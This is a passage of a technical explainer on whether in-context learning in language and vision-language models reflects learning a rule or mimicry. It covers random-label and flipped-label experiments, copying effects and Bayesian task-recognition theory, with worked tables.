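# Learning or Mimicry in In-Context Learning, from Text Models to Vision-Language Models

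## What in-context learning is and how learning could be told from mimicry

A large language model is a program that continues text. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a huge collection of documents. In-context learning is a change in the model's answers that comes from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, someone who wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative can give the model three labeled reviews followed by an unlabeled one. The model often labels the fourth review more accurately than it would have without the first three. Researchers disagree about why. The examples may teach the model a rule, or they may just show it what an answer looks like, trigger a task it learned in pretraining, or give it something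 to repeat.

The term "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. *The Prompt Report* (2024) points out that the paper uses the term both for any prompt that specifies a task, even by an instruction alone, and for prompts with solved examples. The dispute about learning and mimicry concerns the second use.

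### Demonstrations, queries and weights

A demonstration is one solved example, an input x with its answer y. The query is the unsolved case at the end. Each demonstration counts as one "shot", so a four-shot prompt has four of them and a zero-shot prompt has none. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, write the model's choice among a set C of possible answers as

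argmax over y in C of P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

where k is the number of demonstrations and x, without a number, is the query. The zero-shot version is the same expression with P(y | x). Whatever the demonstrations do, they do by standing to the right of that bar.

Fine-tuning, the older way to adapt a model, uses the same kind of pairs to change the model's weights. An algorithm measures the model's error on each pair and adjusts the weights to reduce it, typically over thousands of pairs. The pairs are then no longer needed, because the adjusted weights are used for every later prompt. Demonstrations in a prompt leave the weights unchanged, so they have no effect on later prompts that don't include them.

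A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input; papers also call it an MLLM, LMM or LVLM. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes the usual design, which has a visual encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. The connector converts these lists into visual tokens, which are vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and reduces them to 256 visual tokens by averaging, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The language model receives one interleaved sequence, with the tokens of the first image, then its question and answer, then the tokens of the second image, and so on up to the query. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) notes that in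 the standard set-up the model outputs only text. A four-shot prompt for Gemma 3 with one image in each demonstration and one in the query therefore contains five images and 1,280 visual tokens, usually far more than the words around them. In-context learning with such demonstrations is called multimodal, and its input x is an image plus a question.

### Four ways for examples to raise accuracy

The least demanding process is picking up the format and the label space, which is the set of possible answers shown in the demonstrations. For example, a model asked about the sentiment of a review may reply that the viewer seems to have had a good time. A grading script that looks for the word "positive" marks this wrong. Three demonstrations with one-word answers fix this, and measured accuracy rises even though the model judges reviews no better than before.

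In task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations to identify a task it already knows, then answers from its prior, meaning what it expects from pretraining before it reads any demonstration. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal test for this. Under pure task recognition, the model's prediction depends on the collection of inputs and the collection of answers, but not on which answer belongs to which input. For example, unpaired film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to identify the task.

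A model can also copy answers from the prompt. It may repeat the last answer or the most frequent one, or take a vote in which demonstrations more similar to the query count for more. *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024) writes the weighted vote as a sum. Each candidate answer receives e^S from every demonstration that carries it, where S is that demonstration's similarity to the query, and the answer with the largest total wins. The paper calls these methods shortcuts. A shortcut reaches the right answer without using the rule under test, and it works best when the experimenter picks demonstrations by similarity retrieval, which selects the stored examples most like the query. Papers on VLMs often call one such retrieval method RICES.

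Finally, task learning means using the demonstrations to infer a rule, not learned in pretraining, that maps inputs to answers. It therefore depends on which answer is paired with which input. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the wider terms "skill recognition" and "skill learning", which also cover cases other than classification. It draws a similar distinction between selecting a function the model acquired in pretraining and working out a new one.

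One prompt can set off all four processes together, which is why a rise in accuracy says so little by itself.

### Why the word "learning" is in dispute

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a task from scratch while reading the prompt or recognises a pattern from training. Their terms were meant to fit both cases, and they described a spectrum between them. They thought tasks with made-up words were good candidates for learning from scratch. Translation had to be learned in pretraining, since a few dozen sentence pairs are too few to learn a language from.

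Min and colleagues distinguish a strict and a broad sense of "learning". In the strict sense, a model learns only if it captures the correspondence between inputs and answers in the demonstrations. In the broad sense, it is enough that the model predicts better by adapting to the kind of input, the possible answers and the format. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, use a still broader definition that includes any sequence in which earlier context non-trivially improves later predictions. Their minimal case is a model that reads a vector it never saw in training and reproduces it after a delay. Copying can therefore be a simple form of learning under their definition, while someone using the strict sense would need to rule it out as an explanation. Lampinen and colleagues also want researchers to test separately whether models learn new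 tasks or only recover old ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes an opposing camp which holds that demonstrations only locate tasks from pretraining.

Fixed weights do not rule out learning under the definition used in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), a variant of the standard "probably approximately correct" definition from learning theory. A learner has learnt a task if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new cases is at most a small bound ε, even when those cases come from a different distribution than the examples did. This definition does not require weights to change, so a frozen model with a prompt could qualify, and experiments have to show whether it does. But a model that already knew the task before seeing the prompt could also qualify. De Wynter touches on this problem in remarking that knowing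 is not always the same as learning.

So the definitions differ on two points that an experimenter can at least try to test: whether the model's answer depends on how the examples pair inputs with answers, and whether the model could have had the rule beforehand.

### One prompt, four sets of labels

A prompt might contain three demonstrations, each a short film review followed by a one-word answer, and then a query, with no instruction. One review is favourable ("A warm and funny film") and two are unfavourable ("Two hours I will never get back" and "The plot goes nowhere"). The query is "I left the cinema smiling", and the correct answer is "positive".

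An experimenter can keep the reviews and change their answers, or labels. Correct labels, which many papers call "gold", give each review its true answer. Random labels are drawn from the label space, here by a coin toss for each review. Flipped labels swap the two answers consistently. Substitute labels consistently replace the answers with words or symbols unrelated to the task. For example, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) uses "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. The table shows the answer each process would give to the query if it worked alone.

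| Labels on the three reviews | Format and label space | Task recognition | Copying | Task learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: positive, negative, negative | either word, by chance | positive | negative | positive |
| Random, one draw: positive, positive, negative | either word, by chance | positive | negative (last answer) or positive (majority) | no consistent sentiment rule to learn |
| Flipped: negative, positive, positive | either word, by chance | positive | positive | negative |
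| Substitute: bar, foo, foo | foo or bar, by chance | foo or bar, by chance | foo | bar |

Correct labels, the ordinary case, cannot distinguish task recognition from task learning. They expose copying in this example only because the correct answer differs from both the last answer and the majority answer. If the correct answer matched one of these, a model that copied it would be right, so a real experiment needs many queries with balanced answers.

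Random labels remove the link between each review and its answer. Task recognition still works without that link but task learning does not, which is why the finding that random labels often do little harm mattered so much to the debate. When a prompt has only three examples labeled by coin toss, one prompt in eight gets every label right by chance and one in eight gets every label wrong, so only an average over many draws is informative. Even then, good accuracy with random labels doesn't show that a model is unable to learn, because its prior may already have been enough to solve the task.

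With flipped labels, the prior and the demonstrations favor opposite answers. Wei and colleagues score predictions against the true answers, so a model that follows the demonstrations scores below chance. For example, a model that gets 80% with correct labels would get 20% if it flipped every prediction. A score near 50% is ambiguous, because the model may have dropped its prior without finding the new rule, or may follow each about half the time. The test also requires more than learning, since a model could work out the swap and still answer from its prior.

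Substitute labels, such as "bar" for a favourable review, remove the conflict. Recognising that the task is about sentiment is not enough, because the model must also learn from the prompt which word stands for which sentiment. Pan and colleagues draw a new assignment of labels for every prompt, because models associate even a symbol like "0" with "negative" from pretraining. The model still has fairly little to learn, since it already has the concept of a favourable review and only the link to "bar" is new. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of success might be a more advanced form of task recognition.

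An instruction makes mimicry even harder to distinguish from task recognition. If the prompt opens by asking whether each review is positive or negative, the model can identify the task before it reaches the demonstrations. Copying their format could then be enough to turn a rambling reply into the right word, and the results with correct, random or flipped labels would look just like task recognition.

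A worse problem is that the copying column assumes a copier that ignores what the reviews are about. Suppose the favourable demonstration read "I left the cinema grinning". A model that finds the review most like the query and repeats its label would answer "positive" with correct labels, "negative" with flipped ones and "bar" with substitutes, exactly as a model that had learnt the rule would. Random labels can still distinguish the two, because the copier's answer follows the label of that one review, right or wrong. On a broad definition, this kind of copying counts as learning, since nearest-neighbour classification is a textbook learning algorithm. Demonstrations that do not resemble the query give better evidence that a model has learnt a rule.

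### Tasks with and without an answer of their own

Accuracy on sentiment classification with ordinary labels is weak evidence of in-context learning, because the right answers don't depend on the demonstrations. The same is true of ordinary visual question answering, in which a VLM gets a picture and a question about it. If the picture shows a red bus and the question is what colour the bus is, the answer is "red" whatever the demonstrations contain. When four demonstrations raise accuracy on such questions, the gain may come from shorter answers or from repeating a common one. When they don't, the model may already have been doing as well as its visual perception allows.

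A task is demonstration-dependent if its answer can't be determined without the demonstrations. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorted VLM tasks by whether they are demonstration-dependent, and operator induction is one that is. Each image might show two digits with a question mark between them, where the hidden operation is addition, subtraction or multiplication. For a query with 4 and 2, the answer could be 6, 2 or 8, and prior knowledge can't settle which. A demonstration in which 2 and 2 give 4 rules out subtraction. Another in which 3 and 1 give 3 leaves only multiplication, so the answer is 8. Neither demonstration shows an 8, so copying fails too. Flipped and substitute labels have a similar effect on the sentiment task, because the answer that counts as following the demonstrations then depends on how the demonstrations are labeled.

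Even when a model needs the demonstrations to answer correctly, the rule may not be new to it. Multiplication appears often in pretraining data, so a model that picks it from three familiar operations has arguably recognised a task it already knew. Invented category names are new to the model, but it can copy them from the prompt. If a demonstration labels a photo of an odd object "dax" and the query shows another object of the same kind, the model can answer correctly by repeating the label.

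A harder version would hide an unfamiliar operation, such as twice the left digit minus the right. In the demonstrations, 3 and 1 would give 5, 2 and 2 would give 2, and 5 and 4 would give 6. For a query with 4 and 1, the correct answer would be 7, which appears nowhere in the demonstrations. Even this rule combines arithmetic the model has seen before, and whether a combination is unfamiliar enough to count as new is a matter of degree.

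## Why random labels often do little harm

In 2022, Min and colleagues randomly assigned the labels in a model's demonstrations and found that accuracy hardly changed. Random labels should ruin a model's accuracy if it learns a rule from its demonstrations. Much of the later debate about mimicry is about how generally this result holds.

### The 2022 experiment

Min and colleagues tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They ran each model in two ways and counted each combination as a separate model, for a total of twelve. In the "direct" method, the experimenter gives the model the query and compares the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. In the "channel" method, the experimenter gives the model each candidate answer first, measures how probable the query's text is after it, and picks the answer that makes the text most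 probable.

The 26 datasets comprised 16 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment, hate speech or whether one sentence follows from another, and 10 multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations chosen at random from the training data, and most results are averages over five such sets. Cost limited the tests of GPT-3 and one other large model to six datasets and three sets of demonstrations. Multiple-choice tasks were scored by accuracy, and classification tasks by macro-F1, which averages the scores for each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

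The experiments compared no demonstrations, demonstrations with correct labels, and demonstrations with random labels. In the random condition, each of the 16 answers was drawn uniformly from the label space. Demonstrations with correct labels clearly outperformed no demonstrations in most set-ups. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and most of the gain from having demonstrations remained.

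Some models were exceptions. In classification, three of the direct models were barely better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, and one channel model did better with no demonstrations at all. Demonstrations gave these models no real gain that random labels could remove, and Min and colleagues rightly gave them less weight.

Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks. In classification it lost nearly 10 points but stayed above its score without demonstrations. Four demonstrations were enough for a clear gain, and going beyond eight added little, whether the labels were correct or random. In ordinary supervised training, by contrast, accuracy climbs quickly as labeled examples are added. Min and colleagues suspect that a handful of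 examples is enough to show the format and the label space, while larger numbers help mainly with learning how inputs pair with answers.

### Half of the random labels are right

"Random" is easily heard as "wrong", but in a two-class task a coin toss gives the right label half the time. With eight favourable and eight unfavourable reviews, the average outcome is this:

| | Labeled "positive" | Labeled "negative" |
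|---|---|---|
| 8 favourable reviews | 4 (right) | 4 (wrong) |
| 8 unfavourable reviews | 4 (wrong) | 4 (right) |

With random labels, eight of the 16 pairs are correct on average. Both kinds of review then receive "positive" equally often, so the average prompt contains no information about which word goes with which kind. It also doesn't support the opposite rule, as consistently flipped labels would, so it doesn't move the model away from its prior. Individual prompts vary a good deal. About one in five has exactly eight correct labels, and slightly more than one in five has ten or more.

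Random labels are a mild test when a task has two possible answers, because about half of them are correct by chance. Suppose a model scores 90% when all labels are correct and 50% when all are wrong, with accuracy falling in a straight line between the two. Random labels would then lower accuracy by 20 points, to 70%, which is half the drop caused by making every label wrong. With four possible answers, a random label is correct only a quarter of the time, so the test is harsher.

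Choosing labels uniformly at random can also change how common each label is in the prompt. When Min and colleagues drew random labels in the proportions found in the training data, the performance loss for channel GPT-J fell from 5.0 points to 3.5. Part of the small drop therefore came from the wrong mix of labels in the prompt, although matching the mix also makes more labels right by chance.

### What the demonstrations supply instead

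If the pairing contributes so little, the gain must come from other parts of the prompt. Min and colleagues corrupted those parts one at a time on nine of the datasets.

Min and colleagues first replaced the reviews or questions in the demonstrations with random sentences of similar length from a news corpus, keeping the random labels. This lowered GPT-J's performance by a further 3 to 16 points under both methods, and in multiple choice, direct GPT-J did worse than with no demonstrations. So the demonstrations help partly by showing what kind of text to expect, even when the labels are random. Min and colleagues' explanation is that the right kind of text makes the task more like the text prediction done in pretraining.

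One experiment removed the label space by replacing the answers in the examples with random English words. A sentence about rising revenue might be labeled "unanimity" and the next one "wave". Unlike the substitute labels used to test rule learning, these words had no consistent relation to the inputs. Direct models lost 5 to 16 points compared with random labels from the real label space. The experiment compared only the permitted answers, so replies that a grading script couldn't read can't explain this loss. Channel models lost at most 2 points. They are given the answer and don't have to produce it, which is probably why seeing the possible answers helps them little.

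In the pairing format, each input is followed by an answer. Removing all the labels, or keeping the labels and removing all the inputs, brought scores close to those without demonstrations, or below them. But when the format was kept and real inputs were paired with random English words, channel models retained 75% to 87% of the gain from proper demonstrations. Repeating the query's own text in every demonstration with a random label produced worse results than most other variants, even though the text was highly relevant. Min and colleagues think the repeated text starts to look like a separator between the labels, which would break the pairing format.

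MetaICL is GPT-2 Large trained further on many labeled datasets, with examples laid out as demonstrations followed by a query. Random labels lowered its scores by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, a smaller drop than in almost any other model, although one might expect this training to produce a better learner that depends more on correct labels. With the direct method, it kept 95% of its classification gain even when both the sentences and their pairing with labels were random. Min and colleagues hypothesize that training for in-context learning encouraged the model to use the easiest cues and ignore the rest. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one small model.

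### Measuring how much labels matter

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) objected in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that the claim was too general. They reran the test on 17 classification datasets, mainly with GPT-J and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX, and proposed two ways to measure the harm instead of leaving it to judgement.

The first is sensitivity to label correctness. An experimenter varies the share s of correct labels in the prompt, records the model's performance y at each level, and fits a straight line:

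y = β₀ + β₁s

The slope β₁ is the sensitivity. Yoo and colleagues found an average of about 0.31 in their set-up, so each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowers accuracy by about 0.31 points. Going from all correct to all wrong would lower it by about 31 points. In a two-class task, random labels are wrong about half the time, so they would lower accuracy by about 15 points.

The second measure is the ground-truth label effect ratio, or GLER. It asks what share of the gain from correctly labeled demonstrations disappears when the labels are random:

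GLER = (y_correct − y_random) / (y_correct − y_none)

Here y_none is performance without demonstrations. Yoo and colleagues clip the result between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that random labels do as well as correct ones, and 1 means that they do no better than having no demonstrations. The table gives some of Yoo and colleagues' accuracies in percent, along with the ratio calculated from them.

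| Task and model | No demonstrations | Random labels | Correct labels | GLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2), GPT-J | 75.5 | 53.6 | 90.3 | 1 (clipped) |
| Film reviews (SST-2), GPT-NeoX | 74.5 | 84.9 | 88.3 | 0.24 |
| Type of question (TREC), GPT-J | 21.6 | 28.1 | 49.2 | 0.77 |
| Tone of financial news, GPT-J | 29.6 | 20.2 | 71.0 | 1 (clipped) |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE), GPT-J | 52.7 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 1 (clipped) |

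The most striking case is film reviews, where random labels lowered GPT-J's score by 37 points and GPT-NeoX's by 3. Someone who tested only one of these models would have concluded that Min and colleagues were right if it was GPT-NeoX and badly wrong if it was GPT-J.

In the last row, correct demonstrations improved GPT-J's accuracy on RTE by only one point, so a loss of under 3 points is enough to produce the ratio's maximum value. The ratio is therefore safe to use only alongside the sensitivity and the accuracy under correct labels, as Yoo and colleagues do.

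Much of the disagreement with Min and colleagues comes from experimental choices that look minor. Channel models are less sensitive than direct models to whether the labels are correct, so a study that uses them will find less harm from random labels, though both methods are valid. Sensitivity is also lower when a longer prompt describes the task, presumably because the model then relies less on the labels. It rises with more demonstrations, and it tended to rise with model size up to about 6 billion weights before levelling off.

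Yoo and colleagues' highest sensitivity, 0.815, is weak evidence that the model uses the pairing of inputs with labels, because it comes from a hate-speech dataset in which nearly nine posts in ten have the same label. GPT-J scored 89.5% there without any demonstrations, exactly what it would get by always giving the most common answer. Correct demonstrations lowered this to 80.5% and random ones to 64.0%, but uniform random labels also remove the nine-to-one proportion. When the experimenters instead shuffled the existing labels among the demonstrations, which preserves the proportion and leaves about eight labels in ten correct, GPT-J scored 87.7%. Yoo and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the test on imbalanced datasets with balanced demonstrations. Average sensitivity fell but stayed above zero, at 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J.

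### What a small drop can mean

An average over datasets can hide large losses. If random labels lower scores by 1 point on eight datasets and 20 points on two others, the average loss is 4.8 points, within the range that Min and colleagues reported. Their published results for individual datasets include a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on the financial news dataset. In Yoo and colleagues' test, the individual sensitivities range from slightly below zero to 0.815, so no single number describes them well.

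The small drops on some datasets also have different causes. Some tasks are so familiar that the model only needs to recognize them, a process some researchers describe as Bayesian inference. Other tasks are too hard for the model even with correct labels. RTE has two possible answers, so GPT-J's 53.7% accuracy is close to guessing, and bad labels could hardly lower it. Yoo and colleagues found that tasks with sensitivity below 0.1 were mostly ones on which the model never reached a useful accuracy. An average that includes many of these hard tasks will make labels look unimportant for a reason unrelated to how in-context learning works.

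Even on a task the model does well, a small drop in performance with random labels doesn't show that the model can't use labels, since its prior knowledge may have been enough. The random-label test only shows whether a model relied on the pairing of inputs and labels in one situation.

The large drops, on the other hand, show that the labels can change a model's answers. On film reviews, GPT-J's accuracy was 53.6% with random labels and 75.5% with no demonstrations. If the model had used only the format, the label space and the topic from its prompt, it should have kept at least its zero-shot accuracy. This test doesn't show whether the model learned a muddled rule from the random labels or copied wrong answers from them.

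Min and colleagues' claims were more cautious than those in many later summaries of their paper. They wrote that the model "may ignore the task defined by the demonstrations", and they expected random labels to fail on tasks where the link between inputs and answers is rare in pretraining data.

### Demonstrations that resemble the query

All of these experiments picked demonstrations at random. In practice, people often retrieve demonstrations similar to the test input because this tends to raise accuracy, but random labels then do much more harm.

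*Z-ICL* (Lyu et al., 2022) compared randomly chosen demonstrations with the nearest neighbours of each query on three sets of product and business reviews. GPT-J did about equally well with correct and random labels when the demonstrations were chosen at random, but significantly worse with random labels when they were nearest neighbours. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to a copying effect, in which the model tends to predict the label of the demonstration most similar to the query. To measure the effect, they put the query itself among the demonstrations. GPT-J repeated the attached label 90.8% of the time when it was correct and 73.9% when it was wrong.

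Lyu and colleagues then tried to keep the benefits of relevant text without the copying. For each query, they searched a large corpus of unlabeled text for similar sentences and gave them random labels. With channel GPT-J, this naive version averaged 58.5 over six datasets, below the 61.0 the model reached with no demonstrations. They next replaced each retrieved sentence with the one beside it in the corpus, and each label with a synonym, such as "good" for "great". This raised the score to 65.8, close to the 67.9 from 16 correctly labeled examples. Random labels seem to do little harm as long as the model has no close match to copy from.

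In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023) also found that random labels sharply reduced performance with similar demonstrations on almost every dataset they checked. They single out RTE as an exception. GPT-J was close to guessing on the same dataset, so there may have been little performance to lose.

Tasks with many possible answers show the effect clearly. Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, used retrieved examples to sort requests to a digital assistant into 64 intents. They shuffled the labels among the retrieved examples, which leaves the mix of labels unchanged, so a model that chose the most common label would have performed just as well. Shuffling reduced performance more than the other two kinds of damage they tried, and the loss grew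 with the number of demonstrations. The loss was greater for the larger model, which Milios and colleagues take as a sign that it was learning from the scrambled pairing, while the smaller model could more easily ignore it. Both models remained well above chance, probably because the names of the intents were still informative.

### Tests on newer models

Experiments from 2026 indicate that the 2022 finding that random labels barely affect accuracy does not hold as a general rule. Demonstrations still show the model the format and label space, whether or not their labels are correct.

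The finding about format has also carried over to audio. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the answers between audio clips in prompts for two models that take speech as input, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. Both models followed the answer format as well as before. They recognised speakers' emotions about as accurately, but their transcription became noticeably worse. Mismatched transcripts may mislead a model in a way that mismatched emotion words don't, because transcription, unlike emotion recognition, has no short list of possible answers.

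*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) describes a replication of the random-label result for text, but its results on a task with four answers (dog, cat, bird, fish) mostly don't match it. Each prompt had eight demonstrations describing an animal. When random labels replaced correct, balanced ones, accuracy fell from 78% to 46% for Pythia-1B, from 78% to 73% for Llama-3.2-1B, and from 92% to about 45% for Qwen3-8B. Only the Llama result resembles the one from 2022. Without demonstrations, Pythia scored 80% and Llama 95%, so both did worse with randomly labeled demonstrations than with none. The task is very easy, and by Min and colleagues' reasoning random labels should have done little harm. However, random labels are a harsher test with four possible answers than with two. If each label is drawn independently, only two of the eight are right on average, and one prompt in ten doesn't contain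 the correct answer.

The label space, by contrast, mattered even more than in 2022. Liu replaced the animal names in the demonstrations with a mixture of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words, and less than 0.2% on "dog" when "dog" was correct. When all eight demonstrations were labeled with the same wrong animal, accuracy in the four-answer task was 0% for all three models. These were base models, without the later training to follow instructions, and the largest had 8 billion weights.

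In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had instruction-trained models of up to 70 billion parameters sort political texts into categories. The study is not a direct replication, because they used retrieved examples and changed labels consistently instead of at random, but it bears on whether newer models disregard the labels they are shown. When they kept the retrieved texts fixed and swapped two of their labels, the models' predictions moved towards the swapped labels. Written definitions of the categories in the prompt weakened this effect but did not remove it.

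## Recognising a task already known from pretraining

If random labels often do little harm, the model must be getting the task from somewhere other than the pairing of inputs and answers. The obvious candidate is pretraining, as in task recognition. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) expressed this idea mathematically shortly before the random-label experiments. A later survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits it as the first paper to do so.

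### Inferring the hidden task

Documents are coherent, so a model predicts the next word better if it identifies the kind of document. A short Wikipedia biography, for example, typically goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Xie and colleagues call the kind of document a latent concept, "latent" because the data doesn't include a label for it. In their account of pretraining, a concept θ is first drawn from a distribution p(θ), and then the concept's own distribution generates the document's words. For their proofs, this second distribution is a hidden Markov model, a simple generator that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token at each.

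Their example of a prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On this account, the first two lines are evidence that the text is biographical, and the inference that helps with ordinary documents also produces the answer here. With a finite list of tasks, the model's prediction is

p(y | S, x) = Σ_θ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | S, x)

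S stands for the demonstrations, x for the query, y for a possible answer and θ for a task. The first factor is the probability of the answer if θ is the task. The second is the posterior, the probability of θ given everything in the prompt. The prediction is therefore an average over all the tasks, in which the more probable tasks count for more. The posterior comes from Bayes' rule:

p(θ | S, x) ∝ p(θ) · p(S, x | θ)

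Here p(θ) is the prior probability of the task θ, which reflects how common it was in pretraining, and p(S, x | θ) is the probability that θ would generate the prompt. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

The proof is difficult because prompts don't look much like pretraining documents. A biography would follow "German" with an occupation, not with "Mahatma Gandhi", the start of the next demonstration, so every join between demonstrations adds misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction becomes the best possible one as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity, provided that the evidence about the task in each demonstration outweighs the misleading evidence from the joins. A post by the Stanford AI Lab uses this to explain the random-label results. The inputs, the answers, the format and the pairing of inputs with answers all help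 to identify the task, so a prompt with random labels may still contain enough evidence.

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small networks trained on artificial documents from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the training data came from a single concept or when the prompts used concepts absent from training. The networks also reproduced some known oddities of GPT-3. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points, and in some settings accuracy was lower with a few demonstrations than with none, perhaps because the prompt's unnatural layout interfered at first.

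### Seven flipped demonstrations

A small example with invented numbers shows how the posterior moves. Suppose a model knows two tasks, ordinary sentiment classification and a flipped version in which favourable reviews are "negative". The ordinary task gives a review its usual label with probability 0.9 and the other label with probability 0.1. The flipped task does the reverse. A demonstration with a flipped label is then 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 times as probable under the flipped task, so each one multiplies the odds of that task by 9:

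odds after n flipped demonstrations = prior odds × 9ⁿ

If the flipped task starts at odds of one to a million, the model's answer to a favourable query such as "I left the cinema smiling" changes like this:

| Flipped demonstrations | Odds of the flipped task | Posterior of the flipped task | Probability of answering "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 0.7% | 89% |
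| 5 | 0.059 | 6% | 86% |
| 6 | 0.53 | 35% | 62% |
| 7 | 4.8 | 83% | 24% |
| 8 | 43 | 98% | 12% |

The first four demonstrations have almost no visible effect, although each one shifts the odds by the same factor as the seventh, which changes the model's prediction. Someone who tested this model with four flipped demonstrations would conclude that it ignores labels.

A correct label is 9 times as probable under the ordinary task, so it divides the odds of the flipped task by 9, while a flipped label multiplies them by 9. Random labels therefore tend to cancel out. Eight correct and eight flipped labels leave the odds at one to a million, and the model answers as if it had seen no labels. By chance, though, about one prompt in 26 has at least 12 flipped labels out of 16, which is enough to make the flipped task more probable than the ordinary one. The reviews themselves don't affect these odds,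 since both tasks use the same reviews, but they do make unrelated tasks such as translation less probable.

In real models each further demonstration seems to count for less than the one before. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use the same equation in logarithms, where the evidence is added to the prior odds:

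log posterior odds = log prior odds + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of demonstrations, γ sets the strength of the evidence and α sets how quickly its growth slows. With α = 0 every demonstration counts equally, as in the table. If α were 0.5 and the first demonstration still multiplied the odds by 9, the flipped task would become the more probable one after 40 demonstrations instead of seven.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on sentences from financial news, consistently permuting the three sentiment labels. They varied the number of demonstrations and also adjusted the model's internal activations directly, which their theory treats as a change in the prior odds. The equation's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at r = 0.96 on held-out settings. However, they estimated the prior odds from the same kind of behaviour that the equation is meant to explain, so the fit is better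 evidence for the shape of the curve than for the existence of a flipped task in the model's pretraining.

### Flipped labels do not refute recognition

The model in the worked example follows flipped labels without learning a new rule. Its prior already included both tasks, and the demonstrations only moved probability from one to the other. So a real model's ability to follow flipped labels doesn't by itself show task learning. Pretraining may well have given the flipped task a small prior probability, since web text includes sarcasm, games of opposites and datasets with mixed-up labels.

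Pan and colleagues' formal test would still classify this behaviour as task learning, because the answer depends on the pairing. But a Bayesian recogniser can use the pairing to choose between two tasks it already knows. Flipped labels can therefore rule out recognition in Pan and colleagues' narrow sense but not in the wider Bayesian sense.

This flexibility is also a weakness, because a theory that can attribute any success to a tiny prior on the right task predicts little. It does firmly predict that a model can't select a task whose prior is exactly zero, since zero multiplied by any amount of evidence is still zero. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) give a recent version of the theory in which the error in identifying a task from pretraining falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations, while a task with zero prior can't be selected directly.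 They add that a model may still carry out such a task if someone supplies a plan that breaks it into familiar steps, although the errors of the steps add up.

Labelling reviews with flipped sentiment could combine two familiar steps, judging the review and then giving the opposite word. Whether a model that does this has recognised a task or learned one depends on how finely pretraining is divided into tasks, and nobody has a full list of those tasks for a real model. Xie and colleagues had such a list for their artificial data, and their model failed on concepts it had not seen in pretraining. But they used only five concepts, and *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes later work in which transformers, the networks behind current language models, imitated a Bayesian predictor and still generalised to kinds of function absent from their training.

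There is also evidence that language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. Suppose a model gives the next label a 60% chance of being "positive". If it generates that label, adds it to the prompt and predicts the label after it, the chance it gives to "positive" should still average 60% over many runs, because its own guesses contain no new information. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and a Bayesian learner must have it whenever the order of the examples carries no information. According to the summary in *AutoElicit* (2024), Falck, Wang and Holmes found violations of this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) and argued that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

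The violations are evidence against exact Bayesian updating, but a model that identifies known tasks only approximately could fail the same test. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) allows for this by splitting a model's error into two parts. One part, the "Bayes gap", is the distance between the model and an ideal Bayesian predictor. The other is the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor would have, which shrinks as the prompt gets longer. The formulas describe only the model's predictions. Researchers study how the network computes them through "task vectors", internal activations that seem to encode a task.

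### Why a few examples can be enough

The guarantee that Xie and colleagues proved needs infinitely many demonstrations, whereas people use in-context learning with four or eight. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved a version for finite numbers. It covers any mixture of tasks that meets four assumptions:

- Pretraining has brought the model's predictions close to the true distribution of the text.
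- Once the task is fixed, the texts before and after a line break are nearly independent.
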